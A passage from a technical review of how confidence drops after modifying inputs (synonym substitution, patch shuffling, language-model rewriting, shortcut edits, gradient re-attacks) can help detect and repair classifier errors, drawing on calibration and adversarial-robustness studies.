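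*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* shows that images with the same confidence can have very different logits. A standard network labelled three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph "radio" with confidence 1. The logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000, while the highest logit for any label on a genuine validation image was about 52. Another experiment raised the logits of two labels together. Confidence stayed near 0.6, but the images became steadily more likely to fool a second network. The margin between the top two labels would not have revealed this either, because both logits were rising. It makes sense to store the raw logits too, and to distrust a modified copy whose largest logit is far above any seen on genuine inputs.

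Calibrated probabilities are the right scale for questions about how often errors occur or how much loss they cause, such as how many errors to expect among 1,000 flagged inputs. Log-odds are better for measuring how far the evidence for the original label has moved when confidence is close to 0 or 1. But log-odds compare that label with all the others combined, so they don't distinguish the three edits to the cat photograph, each of which lowers the log-odds by 1.25.

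Logit margins can be compared. On the original photograph, cat leads its nearest rival by 1.25. After the edits, its margin is −0.22, −0.12 and 0.22, where a negative value means the label has changed. Temperature divides every margin by the same number, so it doesn't affect rankings by change in margin. The share of the original margin that an edit removed is often the most useful figure for comparing inputs. Both film reviews lost half of their margin at either temperature. This share also guards against overreading changes in log-odds. A fall in confidence from 0.99999 to 0.9999 is again a change of 2.3 in log-odds, but with two labels the leading one is still 9.2 ahead.

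### Average calibration and individual drops

None of these scales turns a drop into the probability of a correction, even if the classifier is well calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) describes calibration as a marginal property, meaning that it constrains confidence only on average. Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 100 photographs with confidence 0.80, so 80 labels are right. An edit lowers the confidence of 40 of them to 0.50 and leaves the other 60 unchanged. Those 40 might include all 20 wrong labels, or they might include only 8, the same 20% as in the whole group, in which case the drop gives no information about which labels are wrong. The original predictions are perfectly calibrated in both cases.

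The chance of correction is at most 50% in the first case and 20% in the second, and the drop of 0.30 doesn't mean a 30% chance in either. Checking calibration on the edited copies helps, but averages can mislead there too, because a copy that fell to 0.50 from 0.55 is in the same bin as one that fell from 0.80. A search also keeps the copies with unusually large drops, and calibration measured on typical copies may not hold for them.

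*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) shows how calibration can look stable overall while shifting within a narrow range. The researchers made two misspelt versions of each of 4,200 French test questions by leaving out apostrophes, dropping accents or hitting neighbouring keys. The heavier version keeps the lighter one's edits and adds more, altering about 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for the other two types. Two language models screened the versions for changes in meaning, and human reviewers checked a sample. Six open-weight models then chose among fixed answers in seven kinds of task. A softmax over the answers' scores gave the probabilities, so the models acted as ordinary classifiers.

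On the 3,360 test questions, the heavier misspellings lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Yu and colleagues sorted the answers that were originally right by the gap in probability between the top two choices. The quarter with the smallest gaps contained 63% to 97% of the answers that became wrong, depending on the model and the strength of the edits. Kalita and Singh's results on clean images are consistent with this.

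Qwen3-14B's ECE improved slightly, from 6.5% on the original questions to 6.0% on the heavily misspelt ones. But among answers with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 33.6% while average confidence stayed near 46%, so confidence went from slightly too low to much too high. Repair operates in exactly this range, where labels are about to change, and the overall ECE does not show the problem.

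The temperatures were more stable. Yu and colleagues fitted one for Qwen3-14B on original questions and another on heavily misspelt ones, and both were 1.222. Using the temperature fitted on original questions reduced ECE on the heavily misspelt ones from 6.0% to 2.6%. Fitting the temperature on original questions also helped all six models at both strengths of misspelling. So one temperature can correct general overconfidence on mildly edited inputs. It can't fix a local gap like the one above, because it lowers similar confidence values by similar amounts whether or not the question has been misspelt.

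### Calibration under stronger shifts

Stronger changes can break calibration. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn pictures into numerical features, on satellite and aerial scenes with simulated cloud and other disturbances. In the tests that used only colour photographs, encoders pretrained on such scenes had an average ECE of 0.023 on clear images and 0.44 under heavy cloud. For general-purpose encoders, the average rose from 0.024 to 0.25. Calibration on clear images therefore did not predict how poorly calibrated either group would become, or which would be worse. Temperature scaling could not correct this. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy was 0.15, yet nearly every prediction would still have passed a confidence threshold.

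This result probably differs from the French one because thick cloud removes the evidence for the label, whereas a reader can still recover "école" from "ecole". Modifications made for repair should be closer to the French edits. Fitting one temperature on labelled originals and another on labelled modified copies, as Yu and colleagues did, would test this. If the two temperatures are close, one will do for both sets.

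If original and modified inputs need different temperatures, applying each temperature to its own kind of input can create a drop in confidence that the modification did not cause. With two labels, a logit gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. If the original input is scored at T = 1 and the modified input at T = 2, confidence falls by 0.15 even when the modification changes no logits. Each temperature may give better probabilities for its own inputs, but the difference between the two confidences no longer measures the effect of the modification. In that case it is better to compare logit margins or abandon the modification.

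There may be no single calibration method that suits both original and modified inputs. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of medical scanner. Methods that improved calibration on the shifted images often worsened it on unshifted ones. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, so the choice of classifier may matter more than the calibration method.

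Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) showed in *Calibration Attacks* that deliberately altering inputs can also change a model's confidence a great deal without changing the predicted label.

### Calibration is different from error detection

A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help identify its mistakes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares two confidence signals from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. One is the confidence the model states in words, and the other is computed from its internal probabilities. On clean images, the model was 99% accurate and both signals were high, so their calibration plots looked the same. But the stated confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.49, about chance level, while the internal confidence reached 0.92.

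Confidence values can also rank predictions well when they are poorly calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the language model Qwen3-4B had an average AUROC of 0.81 over seven datasets, despite an average ECE of 0.16. That can be enough for a gate, which needs only the ranking. Calibration matters when the user wants to treat the values as probabilities, for instance to estimate how many flagged predictions are wrong.

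Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, explain why calibration can't guarantee good detection. They prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of right predictions above any threshold equals the average confidence above it. If the predictions above a threshold have an average confidence of 0.80, one in five is wrong, and calibration can't lower that share. Huang and colleagues conclude that calibration inherently impairs detection, but this goes further than the theorem, because a calibrated model whose confidences were all close to 0 or 1 would separate right from wrong almost perfectly. Detection is limited because most models make many predictions with confidences between those extremes.

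Some ways of improving calibration make wrong predictions harder to detect. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) examines training methods such as label smoothing, which replaces each fully certain training label with a slightly uncertain one. These methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on all predictions, so the confidence values of right and wrong predictions overlap more. A lower ECE after retraining is therefore no reason to expect a better gate.

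Huang and colleagues instead train a small network to pick a separate temperature for each image, based on whether the prediction was right. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, using 16 labelled images per class. AUROC rose by 6.1% on average over six datasets, compared with about 0.7% for a recent calibration method. It rose from 0.650 to 0.788 on satellite images, but only from 0.807 to 0.812 on bird species. On classes that the small network hadn't seen in training, the gain was at most 0.01 on every dataset.

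This method is useful for selecting which inputs to modify but awkward for measuring drops, because the original and the modified copy would get different temperatures. Their confidences would then differ even if the ratios between the labels' unscaled probabilities had not changed. The user can select inputs with the small network and then measure the drop with one fixed temperature.

### Fitting the probability of correction

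The more direct solution is to estimate the probability of correction from examples. The user takes inputs with known labels, modifies them exactly as the repair procedure would, and records what happened to each pair of original and copy. Only pairs whose predicted label changed are needed, since the others can't be corrections. A simple model such as logistic regression then estimates q, the probability that a change is a correction:

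log[q/(1 − q)] = w_0 + w_1·m + w_2·c + w_3·m′ + w_4·s

The weights w come from the labelled pairs. The features are:

- m, the original label's margin before the modification
- c, the fall in its log-odds
- m′, the new label's margin over the original label afterwards
- s, which is 1 if the new label was the runner-up on the original input and 0 otherwise

The type of modification is worth adding if there are enough examples, because the same drop in confidence can mean different things after a rotation and after a blur.

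With more than two labels, a second model should estimate the probability of damage, because a change can also replace one wrong label with another. The expected effect of a change on accuracy is the probability of correction minus the probability of damage.

The closest precedent is *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024), which trains a calibrator on transformed copies of each image to give high confidence to right predictions and low confidence to wrong ones. It estimates whether the label predicted for the original image is right. Repair also requires knowing whether the label predicted after the change is right, so a calibrator for repair has to be trained on the outcome of the change.

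The main limit will usually be the amount of data. Yu and colleagues tried a natural repair, a spelling checker, on 3,360 heavily misspelt questions. It produced 73 corrections and 47 cases of damage in Qwen3-14B's answers. On the same number of original questions, it produced 2 corrections and 3 cases of damage. Thousands of labelled inputs may therefore yield only about a hundred informative pairs, enough for a handful of features at most. Badly corrupted inputs yield more pairs, but the resulting probabilities apply to similar inputs and may be much too optimistic for clean ones.

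The training pairs should also come from the same search procedure that will run in practice. If the procedure tries 20 modifications and keeps the one with the largest drop, the model has to be trained on drops selected that way, because the largest of 20 will often be large by luck.

Several checks can show whether the fitted probabilities can be trusted. All copies of an input must stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, or the model will be tested on near-duplicates of its training examples. Yu and colleagues also kept questions based on the same passage together. When estimating uncertainty, they resampled whole groups of related questions so that twenty copies of one question would not count as twenty independent results.

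The fitted probabilities then need their own calibration check, against a baseline that gives every change the same probability. With 73 corrections and 47 cases of damage, always predicting 0.61 gives an average squared error of 0.238, and a fitted model that doesn't have a lower error on new pairs isn't useful. A stricter baseline is a model that uses only features of the original prediction, such as its margin. Kalita and Singh found that logit movement adds little to the margin on clean images, so including the drop may well not improve the estimate there. If it doesn't, the user should leave it out.

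## Choosing modifications whose effect can be interpreted

An estimate of the chance of correction must account for the kind of modification, because the same drop in confidence can mean opposite things. Replacing an obscure word in a film review with a common synonym should barely affect a correct prediction, whereas cutting a photograph into pieces and shuffling them should ruin one. The user therefore needs to decide, before running the classifier, how a modification should affect correct and incorrect predictions.

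### Replacing rare words with common ones

Research on adversarial attacks provides some of the clearest evidence that a drop in confidence can count against the original label. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence against attackers who swap words for synonyms until a text classifier makes a mistake. Mozes and colleagues noticed that the attackers' synonyms tend to be rarer than the words they replace. In one attack on IMDb film reviews, a typical replaced word appeared about 1,000 times in the training data and its substitute about 80 times. Swapping rare words for common ones should therefore undo much of an attack while barely changing a review that has not been attacked.

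The method has four steps.

1. Mark every word that is rarer in the training data than a set threshold.
2. For each marked word, collect synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and words with similar numerical representations.
3. Replace the word with the most frequent candidate, if that candidate is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Classify the new text and flag the original as attacked if the confidence drop D exceeds a second threshold, γ.

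Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that the method would flag at most 10% of the unattacked texts in a validation set.

In their example, a sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The attack replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the label becomes negative with 56.3% confidence. The defence changes both words back, and the label returns to positive at 99.9%. Confidence in "negative" falls from 0.563 to 0.001, a drop of 0.562.

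These are the results for RoBERTa on IMDb and on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. PWWS and genetic search are two ways of choosing the synonyms.

| Data and attack | Successful attacks flagged | Clean texts flagged | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 76.4% | 9.3% | 41.0% | 75.4% |
| IMDb, genetic search | 81.5% | 9.3% | 47.7% | 80.6% |
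| SST-2, PWWS | 65.6% | 11.4% | 57.4% | 78.2% |
| SST-2, genetic search | 57.0% | 11.4% | 40.8% | 61.7% |

RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb was 93.4% before any attack, so the substitutions recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to PWWS. The results in the last column were computed without an acceptance rule, so every attacked text takes its new label, whether or not the method flagged it.

The direction of the substitution seems to matter. Mozes and colleagues compared their frequency-guided method with a cruder one that replaces each word missing from the training vocabulary with a random related word. Under the PWWS attack, a small convolutional network had an accuracy of 10.2% on IMDb. The cruder method raised it to 27.4% and the frequency-guided one to 70.2%. Some of that difference may arise because the frequency-guided method also replaces rare words that occur in the training data.

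On clean text, the substitutions lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2. This fits the expectation that correct predictions mostly survive. It also suggests that the method does little to correct ordinary mistakes, because accuracy would have risen if it had fixed many of them without introducing as many new ones. An unusual word is a much more plausible cause of an error when an attacker put it there.

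### How often a flag is right

How likely a flag is to be right also depends on how common attacks are. If half of the incoming IMDb reviews are successful PWWS attacks, 76.4/(76.4 + 9.3), or 89%, of the flags are right. If only one review in a hundred is an attack, the method flags about 76 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 reviews and 921 of the 9,900 clean reviews, so only 8% of the flags are right. Attacks have to make up about 11% of the reviews before a flag is more likely to be right than wrong. Mozes and colleagues tested on equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, so their summary scores apply to the favourable case in which attacks are common.

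It is easier to carry the result from one setting to another in the form of odds:

odds of an attack after a flag = odds before × (0.764/0.093) = odds before × 8.2

The multiplier stays the same as long as the texts, attacks and threshold do. A stricter threshold would raise it. On IMDb, with false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, detection ranged from 33.6% to 90.0%, depending on the attack. If one review in a hundred is an attack, and the method detects 33.6% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, a quarter of the reviews it flags are attacks.

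Relabelling is less demanding than flagging, because a false alarm does no harm unless the label changes. If the user always accepts the label of the substituted text, accuracy on clean IMDb reviews falls by 0.2 points, while accuracy on reviews exposed to PWWS rises by 34.4. The gain outweighs the loss once the attacker targets about 0.6% of the reviews. On SST-2 the loss is 1.8 points and the gain 20.8, so the break-even rate is about 8%. Each substitution is riskier there, probably because one word matters more in a single sentence than in a long review.

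### When a search for synonyms becomes an attack

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) also relies on confidence drops. For each word, it tries the available synonyms and picks the one that most reduces the probability of the true label. It then ranks the replacements by combining that drop with a measure of the word's importance to the prediction. When a review is classified correctly, the true label is also the predicted label, so a repair procedure that keeps the synonym with the largest confidence drop does almost exactly what PWWS does.

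Two simpler attacks in the same experiments show how much harm this selection can do. Both replace randomly chosen words, up to 20% of the text, with WordNet synonyms, and they differ only in how they choose the synonyms. Choosing them at random left RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb at 87.3%, while choosing the synonym that most affected confidence in the true label reduced accuracy to 41.5%.

The frequency-guided defence also uses synonyms, but it chooses them without using the classifier and makes only one new version of each text. Because the synonyms aren't chosen based on the drop in confidence, the drop can serve as evidence about the label. Pixel changes computed from the classifier's gradient don't have this advantage, and neither does a search over rotations and scales, because it keeps whichever setting produces the largest drop.

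An attacker who knows about the defence could restrict the attack to synonyms as common as the original words. In preliminary tests by Mozes and colleagues, this restriction made the attacks much weaker because it left fewer synonyms to choose from. They left open whether their method would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

### Modifications that should lower confidence

Some modifications deliberately destroy the evidence for a right answer. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* uses one in DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object". DeYO adjusts an image classifier's weights using unlabelled test images, so it needs to select predictions that are reliable enough to learn from. It selects an image x only if both of these conditions hold, where x′ is the same image with its patches shuffled:

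entropy(x) < τ_entropy and p_orig(x) − p_orig(x′) > τ_drop

A confidence-drop threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best. When an image's patches are shuffled, a classifier that relied on the water around a duck should lose less confidence than one that recognized the duck's shape, because the patches still contain water.

The choice of destructive change matters too. Shuffling individual pixels destroys the background along with the object. Covering the centre of the picture keeps the background, but may leave much of a large or off-centre object visible. Shuffling patches on a 4×4 grid gave the best results, probably because it breaks up the object's shape and preserves the local texture.

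*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports how often the original labels were right for 50,000 images with heavy random noise:

| Entropy | Drop after shuffling | Images | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | 42,095 | 9.9% |
| High | Large | 1,513 | 33.7% |
| Low | Small | 1,426 | 33.5% |
| Low | Large | 4,966 | 49.1% |

Across all rows, 46% of the predictions with a large drop were correct, against 11% of those with a small drop. A large drop multiplied the odds of an error by about 0.2, whereas the flag in the frequency-guided method multiplied the odds of an attack by 8.2. Applying the drop rule to shuffled images would therefore discard the original labels most likely to be correct. The replacement labels would be useless anyway, because a shuffled image no longer shows the object.

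Part of the difference may come from starting confidence. A label with a probability of 0.10 can't lose more than 0.10, so a very uncertain prediction can't show a large drop. This affects the two low-entropy rows less, and the difference between them is smaller (33.5% against 49.1%). Even in the best group, about half the labels were wrong, so a large drop after shuffling gives a label some support but is far from proving it correct.

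The shuffling test is most useful when the background misleads the classifier. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, certain backgrounds go with certain classes during training but not during testing. In the group where the classifier did worst, the quarter of predictions with the lowest entropy was the least accurate. DeYO raised accuracy in this group from 64.9% to 73.9%, whereas Tent, an earlier method that only makes predictions more certain, lowered it to 54.1%. These gains came from changing the weights, so they support using the drop to select reliable predictions but don't show that it can help find a better label.

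However, Phuong and colleagues point out that some predictions rightly depend on texture or fine detail rather than shape. For instance, if a classifier identifies a fabric by its weave, shuffling large patches may hardly affect its confidence even when the label is right.

### Combining two kinds of change

Phuong and colleagues' method, DualTTA, adds a second change that should leave a correct prediction unaltered. This change adjusts the average and spread of the features in one of the network's layers, which affects properties such as colour, texture and contrast but keeps the objects in place. This requires access to the network's internals. The approach doesn't depend on that particular change, so a user without access could try slightly adjusting the pixel intensities instead.

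DualTTA sorts predictions by two drops:

| Group | Drop after shuffling | Drop after style change |
|---|---|---|
| Likely correct | Above 0.4 | Below 0.7 |
| Likely incorrect | Below 0.4 | Above 0.7 |

It ignores all other predictions. Every prediction in the "likely incorrect" group started with confidence above 0.7, because otherwise its confidence could not have fallen by more than 0.7. A gate that modifies only low-confidence inputs could therefore miss the whole group.

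On 50,000 images with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, 71% of the "likely correct" predictions were right and 82% of the "likely incorrect" ones were wrong. At the highest noise level, the unadapted networks in the study labelled at most 36% of such images correctly, so guessing that every label was wrong would have been right at least 64% of the time. If the 71% and 82% come from the same noise level, the two drops identified wrong labels only moderately better than that guess, but the 71% is a much larger improvement over the overall accuracy.

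Phuong and colleagues also removed each test in turn. On ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with misleading colours, average accuracy was 82.1% with both tests, 74.6% without the shuffling test and 79.2% without the style test. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in different visual styles, the corresponding figures were 61.5%, 61.2% and 59.7%. Shuffling helped more on the digits and the style change helped more on the objects, so a user should pick a modification that suits the suspected cause of error.

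DualTTA responds to a "likely incorrect" prediction by training the network to be less certain about it, without proposing another label. A repair method could use the pattern of the two drops to decide whether to change a prediction, but not to choose the new label.

### Rewriting by language models

A text classifier trained on Amazon reviews may fail on tweets because people write tweets differently. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) use a language model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite each input four times. They then combine the classifier's predictions for the original and the four rewrites. This is a form of test-time augmentation, which means averaging or voting over predictions for altered copies of an input, without changing the classifier.

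They tried two instructions. One asks the language model only to paraphrase the text. The other, called in-context rewriting, supplies 16 examples from the classifier's training data and asks for a paraphrase that could pass as one of them. These are the accuracies of the classifier BERT on unfamiliar data:

| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 52.1% | 53.9% | 88.6% |
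| Paraphrasing | 54.7% | 64.4% | 89.1% |
| In-context rewriting | 56.9% | 60.8% | 89.8% |
| In-context rewriting with a gate | 56.2% | 58.3% | 89.3% |

Inserting or substituting individual words at random lowered BERT's accuracy slightly on average, so the gains from averaging over altered copies depended on how the copies were altered.

The gate in the last row sends a text for rewriting only if the entropy of BERT's prediction reaches a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold using labelled data of the familiar kind. The method rewrote 57% of the sentiment texts, 66% of the toxicity texts and 4% of the news texts. It kept 86% of the gain from rewriting every text on sentiment, but only 64% on toxicity. The toxicity comments that the gate left alone accounted for 2.5 of the 6.9 points gained by full rewriting, so BERT was making repairable mistakes on comments where its entropy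 was low.

Averaging limits the influence of any one rewrite. Suppose there are two labels and the original confidence is 0.80. For the average over the original and its four rewrites to fall below one half, the four drops in confidence must total more than 1.50. One rewrite can't do that alone, since it can lower confidence by at most 0.80. But averaging doesn't protect against a mistake that all four rewrites share.

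The results for individual classes may reflect such a mistake. With in-context rewriting, only non-toxic comments benefited in the toxicity task, and negative texts in the sentiment task gained slightly more errors than corrections. The language model may have been softening insults and complaints. But BERT may instead have been misclassifying too many harmless comments as toxic before the rewriting, so the figures can't confirm this. When corrections favour the milder label, some of the rewrites are worth reading.

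### When a rewrite changes the true label

Softening an insult can cause label drift, where the modification changes the correct label. Song, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*, argue that in-context rewriting makes label drift more likely because its prompt includes the instruction to "change the details of the text if necessary". A language model imitating a happy customer's review may add praise that the original didn't contain.

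Their alternative separates background features, such as tone and sentence structure, from the meaning that determines the label. The prompt allows changes only to the background and lists what must stay the same. For sentiment, the rewrite must keep whether the opinion is positive or negative, how strong it is and what it is about. For toxicity, it must keep every insult word for word and aimed at the same target. For news, it must keep the facts that define the topic.

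Song and colleagues also tested both prompts with GPT-4o, a much larger model than the 7-to-8-billion-parameter rewriters in their main experiments. The table gives average accuracy over seven unfamiliar datasets:

| Classifier | No rewriting | Free rewriting | Background-only rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 62.5% | 63.3% | 71.7% |
| BERT | 57.9% | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-2 | 58.2% | 56.1% | 66.9% |

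Free rewriting barely helped on average, even with the stronger model. On ToxiGen, a set of short statements about social groups, it lowered T5's accuracy from 65.8% to 58.5%. Using a more capable rewriter therefore does not make up for a loose instruction.

More than half of T5's gain from background-only rewriting came from one dataset, an adversarial version of online news comments, on which its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 84.2%. Without that dataset, T5 averaged 65.0% with no rewriting, 64.9% with free rewriting and 69.6% with background-only rewriting. Many of the adversarial comments contain misspelt insults, so the rewriter may have helped by correcting the spelling, much as frequency-guided substitution undoes a synonym attack. The prompt also mentions toxicity repeatedly, and the rewriter's own criteria for what counts as an insult may have contributed to the gain.

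The advantage was less consistent with smaller rewriters. When Llama-3.1-8B did the rewriting, BERT's average accuracy on sentiment was 55.4% with the free prompt and 55.1% with the background-only prompt. On ToxiGen, the background-only prompt lowered T5's accuracy to 62.2%. Song and colleagues suggest that ToxiGen's short, indirect statements have little style that can be adjusted without changing their meaning.

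Label drift occurred even with the stricter prompt. Song and colleagues collected examples in which the original prediction was right and the final one wrong:

- A tweet recommended the Nirvana song "Stay Away". The rewrite treated the title as advice and told readers to steer clear of the album.
- A report about the Nigerian army cutting off Boko Haram's food supply became a description of a product's packaging.
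- A tweet about a footballer with a tight calf became a complaint about a defective product.
- A neutral comparison of video games acquired a negative verdict on the latest one.

In the second and third examples, the rewriter seems to have copied the subject of the Amazon reviews along with their style. These cases show how label drift happens, but Song and colleagues don't report how often it does.

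The rate at which rewrites change the true label matters because a better classifier cannot make up for it. If 5% of rewrites change the true label, a classifier that labelled every rewrite correctly would still be wrong about 5% of the original texts. High confidence on the rewrite does not rule out this error, because a rewrite that changes the label, for example by making the product defective, may well be easy to classify.

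The user can estimate the rate by asking people to label a sample of originals and rewrites separately, without seeing the classifier's answers. A second language model can screen more of them, but it may overlook the same song title or sarcastic remark as the first. For short texts, reading every rewrite that would change a label is safer.

### Editing one known shortcut

Label drift is easier to control when an edit changes a single feature that should not affect the label. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to shortcuts, patterns that helped a model during training but may not hold later. For example, a model that predicts occupations from biographies may use gender as a shortcut. Their method creates one version of the text for each value of the shortcut and averages the model's predictions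 across them.

Their analysis covers tasks with two labels. Let c be the part of the text that bears on the label and s the value of the shortcut. If c and s are independent among texts with the same label, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds(label 1 given c and s) = log-odds(label 1 given c) + λ(s)

λ(s) = log[P(s given label 1)/P(s given label 0)]

Changing the shortcut therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every text. The size of the shift shows how strongly the model relies on the shortcut, but not whether a particular prediction is right.

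Suppose that 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the training data were men. Then λ is 2.94 for a man and −2.94 for a woman. The table shows the probability of "attorney" for two biographies, both originally about men:

| True occupation | From the career details alone | Written about a man | Written about a woman | Average of the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.731 | 0.981 | 0.125 | 0.553 |
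| Paralegal | 0.269 | 0.875 | 0.019 | 0.447 |

The model labels both men attorneys, which is right for the first and wrong for the second. Changing the gender lowers confidence by 0.856 in both cases. If the user accepted the edited version's label, both men would be labeled paralegals, which would correct the second label but make the first wrong. The average gives the right label for both because it removes the effect of the original gender, so the label depends on the career details.

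Averaging with equal weights ranks the biographies correctly but distorts their probabilities, giving 0.553 instead of 0.731 for the attorney. The ideal weights are the probabilities of each gender given the career details. For the attorney, these are 0.708 for a man and 0.292 for a woman, which give an average of 0.731. Users normally don't know these weights, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each version of the text. Their procedure uses equal weights instead if the estimates appear unreliable or the shortcut appears weak in checks on unlabelled texts.

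They tested the edits on six language models trained on biographies with a 95% association between gender and occupation. The test data reversed this association. AUROC, which here measures how well a model separates the two occupations, was 0.271 without the edits and 0.930 with them. Models trained on balanced data reached 0.938. In models without the biased training, the edits raised AUROC on the same test only from 0.762 to 0.792, presumably because those models relied less on gender.

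In another test, models judged solutions to mathematics problems when the user had added an opinion that was usually wrong. Averaging over different opinions raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609 for models without special training. The gain is large, but 0.609 is still poor, because stopping a model from relying on the user's opinion doesn't give it mathematical ability it lacks.

The method works only if the user knows the shortcut and can change it without changing anything else. A fixed rule is enough to swap one opinion statement for another. Changing gender throughout a biography is harder, and Matton and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus for it. Under the formula, such edits should change the log-odds by about the same amount for every text, so a text with an unusually large or small change is worth checking. The edit may have altered more than the shortcut, or the assumption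 of independence may not hold.

### Expected effects and checks

Before using a modification, the user can write down the effect they expect it to have in each case. The entries below are expectations to test on labelled examples, and the third column applies only when the error has the cause named there.

| Modification | If the original prediction is right | If it is wrong | Check that meaning was kept |
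|---|---|---|---|
| Replace rare words with common synonyms | Small drop | Large drop if an attacker planted the rare words | Read each replacement in its sentence |
| Shuffle image patches | Large drop if the label depends on shape | Small drop if background or texture misled the classifier | None possible: the change destroys meaning, so never accept the new label |
| Change an image's colour or texture slightly | Small drop | Large drop if the classifier relied on visual style | Ask a person to name the object in the changed image |
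| Let a language model rewrite freely | Small drop if the meaning survives, large if it doesn't | Large drop if unfamiliar style caused the error | Have people label the original and the rewrite separately |
| Rewrite only the style | Small drop | Large drop if unfamiliar style caused the error | Compare the opinion, insults or facts that determine the label |
| Change one known shortcut | Drop if the original value favoured the label | The same change in log-odds as for a right prediction | Compare the versions word by word and look for unusual changes in log-odds |

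## Lowering confidence until the label changes

A user with access to the model's gradients can compute the change that lowers confidence fastest and apply it until the label changes, instead of choosing a modification for its meaning. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) tested this approach on adversarial examples. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car that detects tampering with a stop sign. If the car discards the image, it won't stop, but braking at every tampered sign is dangerous when the sign showed a speed limit. The car needs the label the sign would have received before the attack.

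A separate detector decides which images are adversarial. The repair method then treats the current label of every flagged image as wrong.

### The re-attack

The simplest version of the method has five steps.

1. Record the label of the flagged image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel lowers confidence in the label.
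3. Shift every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that lowers confidence, and classify the image again.
4. If the label is the same, shift the pixels a little further.
5. Stop at the first new label and return it as the label of the original image.

This version computes the gradient once, as in the fast gradient sign method. A second version recomputes it after every step. A third uses DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the region of every other label and moves the input towards the nearest one. In most tests the three performed about equally well.

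The method lowers confidence in the current label until another label overtakes it, with no set threshold for the size of the drop. Because the search itself causes the drop, only the detector can provide evidence that the label was wrong.

### Why a small step back can recover the label

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label, with a decision boundary wherever two labels tie for first place. A photograph of a cat starts inside the cat region. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change moves the image along the shortest route out and stops just across the boundary, perhaps in the dog region, where a small step back would return it to the cat region.

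In symbols, let C(x) be the label of the original image x, and let δ* be the smallest change that alters it. Removing a small fraction μ of that change restores the label:

C(x + (1 − μ)δ*) = C(x)

The defender sees only x + δ* and has to estimate the direction back. Morimoto and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The attacked image lies very close to the boundary of the original label's region.
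- Only the original label and the imposed one have appreciable logits, so the others can be ignored.
- The model is linear, at least near the image.

In a linear model with two labels, cat and dog, the margin of cat over dog is g(x) = w·x + b, which is positive in the cat region and negative in the dog region. The shortest attack on a cat image moves it along −w. Once the image is in the dog region, confidence in dog falls fastest in the opposite direction, +w. If the attack takes the margin from 1.25 to −0.01, the repair has to move the image less than 1% as far as the attack did.

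Under these assumptions, the new label is always the one the classifier originally ranked second, so the defender could have read it from the classifier's output without computing a gradient. Any repair of this kind should therefore have to beat a baseline that just takes the second-ranked label.

### Recovery after untargeted attacks

Morimoto and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Five of the seven attacks they used follow the model's gradients, while LocalSearch uses only its confidence values and HopSkipJump uses only its labels. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and attack, they selected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. They counted a repair as successful if it returned the original label.

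When the attacker accepted any wrong label, the re-attack recovered at least 91% of the original labels in all 21 combinations. The single-gradient version exceeded 99% in 16 of them. On recordings of ten spoken commands, recovery was at least 97.9% for all five gradient-based attacks.

On CIFAR-10, an iterative gradient attack moved images by an average distance of 0.270, and a re-attack of the same type repaired them by moving them only 0.0008. The repaired images therefore still contained almost all of the attack's changes, although the classifier now labelled them correctly.

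The results also show that the repair doesn't have to reverse the attack. Morimoto and colleagues compared the directions of the repair and the attack on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles. For LocalSearch on CIFAR-10 the score was 0.001, yet the re-attack recovered 91% of the labels. The linear derivation doesn't explain that success. A more likely explanation is that many directions led across the boundary into the original label's region, so a rough one was enough.

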